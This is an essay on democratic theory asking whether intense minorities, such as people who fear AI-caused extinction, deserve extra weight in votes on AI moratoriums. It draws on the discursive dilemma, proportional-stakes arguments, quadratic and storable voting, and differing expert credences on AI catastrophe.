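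Belief can also produce intensity on the other side. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so someone who expects advanced AI to prevent a tenth of those deaths will think that a one-year delay would let about 6 million people die, most of them strangers. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that developing AI is "a moral obligation". He also called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", on the grounds that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own. Someone who held these beliefs would see a halt as a terrible mistake even if they owned no shares in AI companies.

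But Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he would have a reason to oppose a halt even if he held the same beliefs as everyone else. We cannot tell from his essay how strongly he would oppose one without those investments. People who fear delay and have no money in AI, such as a doctor who hopes it will speed up drug discovery, are clearer examples of belief-driven intensity.

### The "Baptists and bootleggers" charge

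Critics of the AI safety movement often accuse it of serving commercial interests. The idea behind the charge comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Some American states made bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle thought that companies likewise seek regulation to protect themselves from rivals, and that they do best when the regulation addresses a genuine public worry.

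Andreessen applied the theory to AI. The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are people who would profit from restrictions on it. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but he argues that the banks captured the reform and ended up much larger.

He also accuses some of the apparent Baptists of being bootleggers themselves. He says people should discount what AI safety experts say because they are "paid to be doomers". He suspects that those who warn about AI while building it are advertising the importance of their own work, and he advises readers to watch their actions instead of their words.

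The charge against the companies is reasonable, but how well it fits depends on the policy. A licensing system with expensive safety tests could help companies that can afford the tests by keeping out start-ups that can't, just as Sunday closing helped the bootleggers. A halt to all training of more powerful systems would stop the leading companies' main project. It might still protect them from being overtaken, but it would be odd for a company to want a halt shortly before selling shares on the promise of growth.

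The charge of self-interest is weaker against safety researchers. People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely than others to look for work on preventing it, so their belief may have led them to the salary. Some of them could also earn more by helping to build AI. The salary might still matter later, if a researcher came to doubt the danger but kept quiet for fear of losing her job. But an engineer at an AI company who came to believe in the danger might keep quiet for the same reason, and she would usually have more money to lose.

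The anti-regulation side also has both Baptists, who sincerely believe that AI will end disease, and bootleggers, who own shares in the companies that sell it. If a financial interest were a reason to ignore someone, people would have to ignore Andreessen too. He writes that impugning people's motives is not enough and that both groups' arguments deserve consideration on their merits.

That concession is right. The theory may explain why a law passes and who shapes the details, but a bootlegger's support for Sunday closing does not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Sixteen years after the original article, Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

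### Campaigning on jobs instead of extinction

Belief-driven campaigners also need allies, and most available allies worry about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which worries about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

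Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling, seeing each message about three times overall. Forcing a choice prevents respondents from saying they are very concerned about everything.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, although one unpopular message accounted for much of the poor mental health result. Messages about existential risk, including human extinction, scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

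Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives, but acknowledge that they did not test these explanations. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. The test cannot distinguish someone who gives extinction a 1% chance from someone who gives it a 30% chance but hates thinking about death, because both might pass over the message.

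The scores are also relative, so a message that comes last may still persuade people on its own. Choosing a message in a survey is much easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A repeat of the test might also give a different ranking, because the study predates the surge of concern in autumn 2026, when Coxon's warning reached an enormous audience and most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

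The researchers work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They openly seek public pressure for policies that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They worried that the technology lobby would otherwise get its way, partly because its allies were setting up political committees to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI.

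They advise campaigning on jobs, children and relationships, and then pushing for general measures such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. A law prompted by chatbots that harm teenagers could create a regulator that later deals with more dangerous systems. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security eventually merged into one cause. They admit that the plan could stall at something like age limits for chatbots.

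Under this strategy, a belief-driven minority would lead a movement whose members mostly joined for other reasons. This is not unusual and need not involve deceiving anyone. But a parent's signature on a petition about chatbots is not evidence that she agrees AI may kill everyone.

### One policy with three reasons

Suppose 900 citizens vote on a moratorium on AI development. A third are workers who expect AI to replace them, a third are householders whose electricity bills have gone up because of data centres, and a third think AI could cause human extinction. Each group thinks only its own reason is sufficient to justify a moratorium.

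| | Job losses justify a moratorium | Electricity bills justify it | Extinction risk justifies it | Supports the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 workers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 300 householders | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 300 who fear extinction | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Rejected, 600 to 300 | Rejected, 600 to 300 | Rejected, 600 to 300 | Accepted, 900 to 0 |

The moratorium has unanimous support, yet a two-thirds majority rejects each reason for it. This is a version of what political theorists call the *discursive dilemma*, in which a group's votes on the reasons for a decision conflict with its vote on the decision itself. Christian List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives the example of legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, but for scientific, religious or economic reasons that the others don't accept. The policy passes if they vote on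 it directly, but fails if they vote on each reason first and let those results decide the policy.

List shows that this conflict need not be rare. Suppose each citizen has a 30% chance of accepting each of the three reasons, and accepting one doesn't affect her chance of accepting another. The chance that she rejects all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In a large population, about 66% will therefore accept at least one reason and support the policy, although only 30% accept any particular reason. With three reasons, List finds that the conflict is almost certain in a large group whenever the chance of accepting each reason is between 21% and 50%.

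Real worries about AI overlap more than this. Travis M. found that people who worried about any one of 16 possible harms tended to worry about the others too, with an average correlation of 0.48. In the extreme case, where the same 30% of people accepted all three reasons, the moratorium would get only 30% of the vote. A campaign that adds together the numbers of people worried about jobs, bills and extinction will count many of them more than once. But people with several reasons are more reliable allies, because if one worry is removed, they still have the others.

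Opposition to data centres looks a little like the example. About three-quarters of voters opposed having one in their community, but when TrueDot.ai asked what worried people about data centres, the most common answer was electricity bills, at 23%, while 15% named harms from AI. Most voters could still agree with the same reason. The Texas poll suggests that a large majority there would agree that bills are a problem, even if many have a different main worry.

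### What the vote authorises

Suppose that after the 900 citizens vote, the government guarantees the workers' incomes and makes AI companies pay the householders' extra electricity costs. If this satisfies both groups, they no longer have a reason to want the moratorium, and they may want the benefits of AI. A second vote would then go 600 to 300 against it. If the government had compensated only the workers, the moratorium would have survived by 600 to 300, so an AI company that wanted to end it would need to win over many people in both groups.

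Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable, which suggests that some workers would object to losing their jobs even if they kept receiving full pay. Still, paying workers and householders what they expect to lose might answer their concerns. It would not help people who fear extinction, because they would still expect to die.

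Whether the first vote still counts depends partly on what makes a collective decision legitimate. List contrasts two accounts. On the minimal liberal account, citizens need to agree only on what to do and can keep their reasons private. The first vote therefore made the moratorium legitimate, and it remains the law until a majority repeals it. On the comprehensive deliberative account, a decision also needs public reasons that the group has accepted together. The moratorium never had such reasons, so it lacked full authority from the beginning.

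Neither view gives the people who fear extinction a mandate to keep the moratorium going once the others have changed their minds. They can't argue that the public voted to prevent extinction, because two-thirds of the public rejected that reason. They might have a fair complaint if the workers had promised them continued support in return for their help, but the workers didn't make that promise just by voting for the same policy.

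The minimal liberal account is attractive for many decisions. As List points out, people can agree that everyone has human rights while disagreeing about where those rights come from, and an official statement about their source would only annoy some of them. That works because the different reasons support much the same policy for as long as anyone can foresee. But the reasons for a moratorium on AI support different policies that are all called a moratorium.

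The workers want to stop companies from using AI to replace staff, including modest systems that already exist. The householders want to stop new data centres in their area, whatever they are used for. The people who fear extinction want to stop anyone anywhere from training much more powerful systems, but would not object to a data centre that ran a supermarket's accounts. The workers would end the restrictions after compensation, the householders after new power stations are built, and those who fear extinction after researchers have shown how to control the technology. Legislators have to set a law's scope and end date, so they cannot avoid deciding which reasons they are acting on for long.

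Lundry counted seven moratoriums or pauses on local ballots in November 2026, all in Maine, where the side that wanted restrictions averaged 74% of the vote. Those votes authorise the towns to stop construction temporarily. A campaigner who cited them as support for an international halt to AI training would be claiming far more than the voters decided, even if some of those voters would have agreed with her.

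A more honest proposal would include its reason, for example by asking voters to halt training of the most powerful systems until independent scientists judge them controllable. If that passed, compensating workers would not undermine it. But the campaigners might well lose the vote, because they would give up the support of everyone who wanted something else. With only 300 votes out of 900, they would have to persuade the majority that the danger is real, or argue that their own votes should carry more weight because they care much more.

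## Arguments for giving intense minorities more weight

Many institutions already give some people more say than others, although the idea sounds undemocratic. Only a town's residents can vote for its council, however much outsiders care about the town. Shareholders usually have one vote per share. Political theorists have defended extra weight for intense minorities on grounds of welfare, fairness, stability and liberty.

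### The welfare argument

Suppose that collective decisions should do people as much good as possible. How strongly people prefer one policy to another is a reasonable guide to how much good or harm each policy would do them. Majority rule doesn't take strength of preference into account, so it sometimes results in the worse policy. A rule that added up strengths of preference would do so less often.

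*Voting Squared* gives the example of a community voting on a new park. A large minority, including pensioners and parents of small children, has much to gain from it. Slightly more than half the voters hardly care but would rather not spend the money, and they can stop the park even if the minority would gain more than the majority would lose.

Majority rule maximises welfare when everyone cares equally. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Structure of the Models*, imagine 100 voters, of whom 51 favour a law and 49 oppose it. Each would accept $100 to give up his preference. The law passes, and its benefits of $5,100 exceed its costs of $4,900. But if each opponent would need $200, the law would still pass, even though its costs would be $9,800.

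The main objection is that nobody knows how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Money is an imperfect unit, and ratings out of ten are no better, because one person's eight may be another's five. Casella and Sanchez write in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that this problem "has no fully satisfactory answer", but they side with Dahl, who thought that "we must guess intelligently about such things".

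Dahl's position seems right for extreme cases. Even Buchanan and Tullock, who were sceptical of comparing satisfaction between people, thought that a voter facing execution would, in some circumstances, care more about the decision than the voters who wanted him dead. People can recognise a very large difference without a precise unit of measurement, but they have trouble when the totals on the two sides are close.

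The welfare argument also protects a minority only when its losses exceed the majority's gains. In the first version of the dam story, the argument justifies rejecting the dam, because the residents' losses are far greater than the savings on water. But if the reservoir served a city of 300,000 people who each saved £100, they would save £30 million in total, more than the residents' £20 million loss, and the same argument would justify flooding the valley. Someone who thinks the residents should be able to refuse however large the city is needs an argument about rights.

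### The fairness argument

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey start from what people are owed and propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". They define a person's stakes as how much the decision affects that person's interests, which include everything that makes a life go well, not just money.

One argument for giving more power to people with more at stake appeals to equal respect, which is also the usual argument for equal votes. On this view, a democracy respects its citizens equally by giving their interests equal consideration. Equal votes do this when a decision affects everyone about equally. But when a decision would ruin some people and barely affect others, equal votes let the people who are barely affected control the lives of those who might be ruined, so equal consideration requires giving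 those at risk more power.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also appeal to autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. They argue that a person should make the decisions that affect only her, and that when a decision affects several people unequally, those with more at stake should have more influence. Basic rights fit this pattern, because a person has nearly all the stake in what she believes and whether someone may beat her. Local government fits it too. National elections usually give everyone one vote, which they think is acceptable because citizens' stakes in the general direction of a country are roughly equal.

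*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different voter, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses on the issue that matters most to them. If votes were proportional to stakes, all three would pass.

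Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that proportional votes would do the most good under certain conditions. If each person gets votes equal to the amount she stands to gain or lose, and votes for the option that is better for her, the side with more at stake in total wins. In the first version of the dam story, each resident would get 50,000 votes and each water customer 100, so the dam would lose by 20 million votes to 60,000.

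Their theorem also allows for *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. To apply this view, one gives more weight to the gains and losses of people who are poor or ill before working out the votes. The rule has another advantage over ordinary majority voting, in which one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. With proportional votes, each option in effect has a total score, so such a cycle cannot occur.

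Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if officials knew everyone's stakes well enough to assign votes, they would still need an election, because they may know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option she prefers. Officials can easily see that a family on the valley floor has a lot at stake, but they need its vote to learn whether it would rather keep the house or take the compensation and leave.

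A more serious difficulty is deciding how much each person has at stake. A government could give its supporters more votes by declaring that they had more to lose. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, whose view Angell and Huseby discuss, also fear that people with property in many places would get more votes than people with little. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among all the decisions that affect them.

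Angell and Huseby reply that people with more money at stake do not necessarily have more at stake overall. A billionaire's investment may matter less to her than a site matters to a poor community whose traditional way of life depends on it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's prioritarian version would reduce that problem by favouring people who are badly off, but Angell and Huseby reject it because they think a person's voting power should depend only on how much a decision affects them.

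Brighouse and Fleurbaey present their principle as a general guide rather than a formula, and it is most convincing when used that way. It explains well why a village should decide where to put its own playground, but using it to give each of 50 million voters a different number of votes on a tax bill would be much harder.

### The stability argument

A government needs people on the losing side of a vote to keep paying taxes, obeying laws they dislike and accepting election results. If the majority overrides a minority on something the minority cares about desperately, the minority may stop cooperating. A majority that hardly cares would lose little by giving way, so doing so is prudent even if the minority has no right to win.

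Kendall and Carey were concerned that a political system defeats its own purposes if it throws away cooperation it could have had. In their example, two couples are choosing how to spend the evening. If the others insist on bridge, the exhausted Mr Smith will play grudgingly, and they risk a quarrel over something that hardly matters to them. Kendall and Carey did not think that intense preferences should win "just because they are intense".

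Hill notes that Dahl blamed intense preferences about the western lands for the American Civil War, which he called one of the bloodiest in Western history. Dahl thought probably nobody would defend majority rule in every situation. Kendall and Carey complained that he gave no ethical reason for making exceptions and relied on stability instead. Morgan, an early critic, similarly objected to his "refusal to wrestle with ethical issues".

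The Civil War also shows what is wrong with the argument. Kendall and Carey quote the last Senate speech of John C. Calhoun, the South's leading defender of slavery, who warned in 1850 that agitation over slavery would break up the Union. He was right about the danger, but he spoke for an intense minority of slaveholders, and giving way to them meant keeping millions of people in slavery. The enslaved people had far more at stake than anyone else, but they had no vote and much less power to threaten the Union.

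The stability argument favours minorities that can cause trouble, who may not be the ones with most to lose. Acting on it also encourages groups to look more desperate than they are. And a government that regularly gives way to threats may lose the cooperation of people who obey the law and make no threats. The argument still gives governments a reason for caution, because civil peace is worth a great deal, but it doesn't justify more than that.

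Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on his book, quotes his conclusion: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". On this view, no constitution can automatically make the majority give way only when the minority cares a lot and the majority doesn't. Dahl considered and rejected two American institutions that supposedly protect intense minorities, judicial review and the Senate. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, whether or not they care about the issue, but no extra weight to an intense minority scattered across large ones.

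Dahl thought that minorities' main protection is the values most citizens share, which rule out the worst policies before anyone votes on them. He also thought that any active and legitimate group in the United States had a good chance of making itself heard at some stage. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, objects that Dahl's description of American politics had become his ideal of democracy, even though most citizens in it were passive. A system in which active groups get heard does little to help people who care intensely but are too poor or disorganised to be active.

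### The liberty argument

According to the liberty argument, each citizen has an equal share of political influence and should be free to use it as she likes, as long as everyone else keeps an equal share. She should therefore be free to give up influence over issues she hardly cares about in return for more influence over those that matter most to her. This argument does not require anyone to measure intensity.

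Buchanan and Tullock describe how legislators already give intense minorities more weight by trading votes, which Americans call *logrolling*. One legislator supports another's harbour in return for support for her own hospital. Buchanan and Tullock were mainly explaining how voting rules work, not defending a right to trade, but they objected to the habit of treating such deals as a defect in democracy. They pointed out that voters face a long series of decisions, so someone who cares little about today's vote can give it to someone who cares a lot and can return the favour later. These trades depend on people caring more about some issues than others.

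To see when trading helps, suppose three villages each have one vote on a shared council, and each wants a bridge. A bridge is worth £10 million to its own village and costs each of the others £1 million in taxes. If the council votes on each bridge separately, all three lose by two to one, as in Angell and Huseby's example. But if two villages agree to support each other's bridge, both bridges pass. Those two villages each gain a net £9 million, while the third loses £2 million.

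The main objection is that deals can harm people who take no part in them. Suppose a bridge is worth only £3 million to its own village and costs each of the other two £2 million, so every bridge does more harm than good. Two villages can still gain £1 million each by trading votes to get both their bridges built, while the third loses £4 million. If a different pair makes the same kind of deal in each of three years, every village gains £1 million twice and loses £4 million once, which leaves it £2 million worse off than if nobody had traded.

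Research on vote trading has found the same problem more generally. Casella and Sanchez report that trading votes for votes can leave everyone worse off and may fail to reach an option that a majority prefers to every alternative. With a large electorate, a competitive market where people buy and sell votes for money before a majority vote would produce less welfare than a ban on trading, even ignoring the unfair advantage it would give to the rich.

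### Storable votes and quadratic voting

Economists have designed two voting systems that let voters move their own influence from one issue to another, which gives them much of the freedom of vote trading without needing a trading partner.

With *storable votes*, each person gets a fixed number of votes to divide among several referendums. Suppose 100 people have four votes each for four referendums. One is on building a dam, which 60 voters mildly favour and 40 strongly oppose. If the 60 cast one vote on each referendum and the 40 put all four votes on the dam, the dam loses by 160 votes to 60. The minority wins on the dam by giving up any say in the other three decisions.

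In a large electorate, voters do best to put all their movable votes on one issue, so storable votes show which issue each person cares about most but not by how much. Casella and Sanchez therefore recommend a simpler version for big elections, in which everyone has one ordinary vote on each issue and a single bonus vote to use on any issue.

*Quadratic voting* makes it increasingly expensive to concentrate votes on one issue. Each person gets the same number of credits, and casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits:

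| Votes on one issue | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

A voter with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue, or five votes on each of four. She can still concentrate on what matters most to her, but she then casts ten votes in total instead of 20.

The rule uses squares so that the cost of each extra vote rises roughly in line with the number of votes a person already has. A sensible voter keeps buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. If a vote on the dam is worth 9 credits to her, she stops at five votes, and if it is worth 19, she stops at ten. Someone who cares about twice as much therefore casts about twice as many votes, and the side with the greater total intensity wins. If every vote cost the same, anyone who cared slightly more about one issue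 would have a reason to spend all their credits on it.

This result depends on voters thinking that each extra vote is equally likely to change the outcome. Casella and Sanchez note that nobody has yet developed a full theory of how people should behave when quadratic voting covers several issues at once.

Both systems also measure intensity only relative to a person's other concerns. Someone about to lose her home gets the same number of credits as someone who is mildly interested in politics and will be fine whatever happens. If both use all their credits on the dam, they have equal influence over it. This is fair under the liberty argument, because each person has used an equal share as she chose, but under the welfare argument the first person's loss should count as larger.

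### A test on four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested simplified versions of both systems on real political questions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They chose four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot:

- allow bilingual classes in public schools again;
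- require police to check the immigration status of people who commit infractions and to report undocumented immigrants;
- make teachers work five years instead of two before they can get tenure;
- require a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

Participants first said how they would vote on each proposition and then divided 100 points among the four by importance. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of the two systems. Those using storable votes got a single bonus vote. Those using quadratic voting chose between casting four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2. These options kept the main feature of the full system, which is that a person's total voting power falls as she concentrates it, in this case from 4 to 3.6, 3 or 2. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed,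 to give people a reason to choose carefully.

Neither system changed any of the results. The immigration proposition came closest, failing by 129 votes to 125 under majority rule and by 181 to 170 with bonus votes included.

Casella and Sanchez could learn little from one small electorate about how often a system would help an intense minority, so they simulated many more. They created 10,000 artificial electorates for each system by drawing people at random from their original samples, and they used several assumptions about how people would cast their votes. On average, a minority won at least one of the four propositions in 35% of the simulations with storable votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting.

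They then used the points to judge whether the results were better. They scored each system on a scale from 0%, the expected result of deciding by coin toss, to 100%, where the side with more points always wins:

| | Majority rule | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Storable votes sample | 71% | 85% |
| Quadratic voting sample | 94% | 98% |

The figures for the two systems come from different groups of people, so they do not show that quadratic voting is better than storable votes. When Casella and Sanchez combined the two groups, storable votes scored 94% and quadratic voting 97%, compared with 89% for majority rule. These gains were encouraging but modest, and the differences between systems were not statistically significant.

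In simulations using the choices participants had actually made, 28% of minority victories under storable votes lowered total welfare, as did 36% of those under quadratic voting. One reason may be that participants chose the single heavy vote too often. Forty percent chose it, although in theory only 24% should have.

The test gives some reason to doubt Dahl's conclusion that no procedure could help. A voting rule can sometimes let intense minorities win without any official having to judge who cares most. But the rule requires voters to decide several separate issues at once, and legislatures make most important political decisions.

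The study also leaves open whether anyone's life would have gone better. Casella and Sanchez treated the points as a measure of welfare, so a participant who gave 80 points to the immigration proposition because her father might be deported counted the same as one who gave it 80 because of a false rumour about crime.

### How elections already reward intensity

Ordinary elections may already favour intense minorities. In Hill's model, candidates who care only about winning votes sometimes take the minority's side. Suppose supporting the dam would make each of the 600 people who want it one percentage point more likely to vote for a candidate, because most of them choose on other grounds. It would make each of the 400 opponents 20 points less likely to vote for her. She would expect to gain about 6 votes and lose about 80, so she opposes the dam.

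Voters in the model show how much they care through rallies and donations, which must take enough effort or money that people with mild preferences would not bother to imitate them. Hill shows that letting voters communicate in this way can increase total welfare, even after subtracting the effort and money spent. In the main version of his model, this happens when intense voters care more than five times as much as the others. The minority then gains more than the majority loses.

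In the *Model Extensions* chapter of *Frustrated Majorities*, Hill (2022) finds that candidates side only with minorities that have a sufficient combination of size and intensity. Ten people in a city of a million would probably get nothing, even if they were desperate.

*Politicians Side with Intense Minorities* (Hill 2022) describes two cases that fit the theory. In the early 2000s, majorities of Americans supported federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, but federal policy remained strict for most of the decade. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, large majorities supported new gun regulations, but Congress passed none. Hill finds that an intense minority appears to have used costly political action to show how strongly it opposed the regulations.

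Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and both have other possible explanations. Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023), reviewing *Frustrated Majorities*, argue that American institutions also frustrate majorities, partly because opinion in congressional districts can differ from national opinion. They ask whether intensity can be used to predict when a majority will lose, or only to explain the loss afterwards. They also ask what to conclude about people who lack the time or money for political action. A nurse working two jobs may care as much as a retired gun owner who attends every meeting, but her representative is less likely to find out.

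### Which arguments depend on why people care

The welfare argument works only if intensity reflects what people really stand to gain or lose. In the second version of the dam story, where 400 voters fear that the dam will burst, adding up everyone's strength of preference gives nearly £20 million against the dam and £54,000 in favour. The welfare argument therefore seems to require stopping it. But if the concrete is sound, stopping the dam leaves all 1,000 voters £100 worse off, including the 400 who feared it. Their intensity measures the harm only if they are right about the concrete, which the majority disputes.

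Peter Jones objected on similar grounds to treating strong beliefs like strong preferences. A defender of the minority could reply that strong conviction is evidence of being right, but that would be a different argument, about knowledge instead of welfare. Fear itself causes some harm, since people who live below a dam they expect to burst are miserable. Their misery deserves some weight even if the dam is safe, though much less than the deaths of everyone in the town.

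Under the fairness argument, the fearful voters get no extra weight, because everyone in the valley would drown together and so has the same stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly is not enough to justify more power, and they would not give experts extra votes where people's interests conflict. They do think people should be free to vote according to any reasonably informed belief, so the fearful voters would keep as many votes as their neighbours.

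The same reasoning applies to human extinction, which would kill campaigners and sceptics alike. If anything, a principle of proportional stakes would give more power to young people, who have more years to lose, and to foreigners, who usually have no vote on American AI policy but would die too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour some kind of world government for decisions with worldwide effects.

The stability argument doesn't depend on the minority being right. People who expect the government's policy to kill their children may stop cooperating even if their fear is unjustified, and a prudent majority would take that into account. But how much the majority should concede then depends on how much trouble the minority could cause. A law-abiding movement would have a weaker claim than one that blocks roads, which is a strange result for a theory of what citizens deserve.

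The liberty argument also applies regardless of why people care. Under quadratic voting, a campaigner who puts all 100 credits on a halt to AI development gets ten votes, whether she is protecting her job or trying to save humanity. Motives don't matter to Hill's candidates either. Many opponents of stem cell research had no personal stake in it and objected on moral grounds, but their votes were worth as much to a politician as anyone else's.

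However, the campaigner gets her ten votes only by giving up her say on schools, health care and every other question. If she expects everyone to die, she may think that worthwhile. But if AI were the only question on the ballot, she would have nothing to give up, and everyone else could spend 100 credits on it too.

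## Why strong beliefs differ from strong preferences

Peter Jones thought that rules for weighting intensity can fail to distinguish wanting something from believing something. In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making*, he accepted that strength of feeling should ideally influence decisions about what people want, but questioned whether it is relevant to decisions that call for a judgement, such as whether a policy will work.

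Suppose four friends are choosing dinner and one of them can't stand mushrooms. The stronger her dislike, the better the reason to cook something else. Now suppose the friends have picked the mushrooms themselves and are wondering whether the mushrooms are poisonous. If one friend insists passionately that they are safe, her passion doesn't make them safer, and the others would want to know how she can tell.

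Jones asked how far this counts against three processes that respond to intensity: pressure groups, vote trading and point voting. In point voting, each person divides a fixed number of points among several issues; quadratic voting is a more elaborate version. A ballot with 80 points against the dam does not show whether the voter owns a house in the valley or doubts that the concrete will hold. The same is true of the single bonus vote that Casella and Gelman proposed in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (2008). A legislator who trades her vote on a hospital for a vote against the dam could also have either reason.

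Lobbying is a partial exception, because people who write to their representatives usually give their reasons. A representative who read the letters could separate claims about lost homes from claims about engineering. But if she only counts the letters or estimates how many votes she might lose, both kinds of claim have the same effect on her.

### What people would want if they knew the facts

If a democracy should not take every strong preference at face value, it could try to count the preferences people would have if they were better informed. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's *actual preferences*, which show in what they say and choose, from their *informed preferences*, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. An actual preference that disagrees with a person's informed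 preferences is mistaken.

Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron thinks the best is medicine B, which would be quite ineffective. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi thought ethics and welfare economics should use Ron's informed preferences to measure how well his life goes.

The distinction works well for the dam. Full information would not change the minds of residents who stand to lose their homes. If the dispute is instead about whether the dam will burst, what each side would want if fully informed depends on whether the concrete is sound. If it is flawed, the 600 people who voted for the dam are making Ron's mistake. Since everyone in the valley has the same stake in this second dispute, fully informed voters would all be on the same side.

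Nobody can directly observe which side that is, since informed preferences are, as Harsanyi acknowledged, theoretical constructs. He also accepted that nobody can predict the future, and suggested listing likely scenarios and assigning them reasonable probabilities based on the best information available. A doctor can do roughly this for pneumonia, but people disagree about which probabilities are reasonable for advanced AI, so the proposal leads back to the original dispute.

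### Voters who answer different questions

Voters may be answering different questions. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff pointed out in 1994 that some people vote for what is good for themselves, while others vote for what they think is good for everyone. In his example, described in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024), option A would benefit 40% of voters and option B the other 60%. In each group, 80% believe B is better for the community and 20% believe A is.

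Suppose everyone who would benefit from A votes out of self-interest, and everyone who would benefit from B votes for the common good. A gets the votes of the entire first group, or 40% of the electorate, and a fifth of the second group, or another 12%. It wins with 52% of the vote, although most people would be better off with B and most think B is better for the community.

*The doctrinal paradox and the mixed-motivation problem* (Bovens 2006) connects Wolff's example to a puzzle about courts, in which the judges' votes on each issue in a case conflict with their votes on the verdict. Both are related to the discursive dilemma. In the moratorium example, citizens gave different answers to three questions about what would justify a moratorium, whereas Wolff's voters disagree about the purpose of voting.

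A vote of this kind is hard to interpret even when every vote counts equally. If votes were weighted by how strongly people felt, the result would combine some people's estimates of their own gains with other people's estimates of everyone's gains, which differ greatly in size.

### Two disputes with the same numbers

A town of 100 people is deciding whether to block a data centre, and everyone agrees on the facts. Blocking it would make each of its 10 neighbours 19 units better off, in some common measure of well-being. It would make each of the other 90 people 0.9 units worse off, perhaps because the town would lose tax revenue. The neighbours would gain 190 units in total and the others would lose 81, so the net gain from blocking it would be 109.

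The same town then votes on slowing down AI development. Everyone would lose 1 unit from a slowdown. But if AI would otherwise cause a disaster, the slowdown would spare each person a loss of 100 units. Ten people put the chance of disaster at 20%, so a slowdown is worth 20 − 1 = 19 units to each of them. The other 90 put the chance at 0.1%, so to each of them it is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 units.

These credences are realistic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, brought together experts worried about AI and a group of sceptics, most of whom had strong forecasting records. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

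| | Blocking the data centre | Slowing down AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference of the 10 | +19 each | +19 each |
| Strength of preference of the 90 | −0.9 each | −0.9 each |
| Sum of everyone's strengths | +109 | +109 |
| Result of a majority vote | Fails, 90 to 10 | Fails, 90 to 10 |
| Expected total gain if the minority is right about the facts | +109 | +1,900 |
| Expected total gain if the majority is right about the facts | +109 | −90 |

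The two disputes have the same vote count and the same intensity on any measure, but the sum means something different in each. For the data centre, +109 is how much better off the town would be. The majority can check that figure and accept it, even if they would still rather have the tax revenue.

Nobody in the town believes that the slowdown's total is +109. If 20% is the right estimate, all 100 people gain 19 units each, and 1,710 of the 1,900 units go to the 90 who voted against it. If 0.1% is right, all 100 lose 0.9 units each, including the 10 who desperately wanted a slowdown. Adding +19 for some people to −0.9 for others treats the risk as high for the people who fear it and low for their neighbours, when everyone faces the same risk.

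Being "right" here means holding the credence that the available evidence supports. The actual outcome would be more extreme than either group's expected total. A slowdown would be worth 9,900 units if it prevented a disaster and −100 if there was none to prevent. The absence of a disaster would not prove the sceptics right, because people who put the risk at 20% also expect no disaster.

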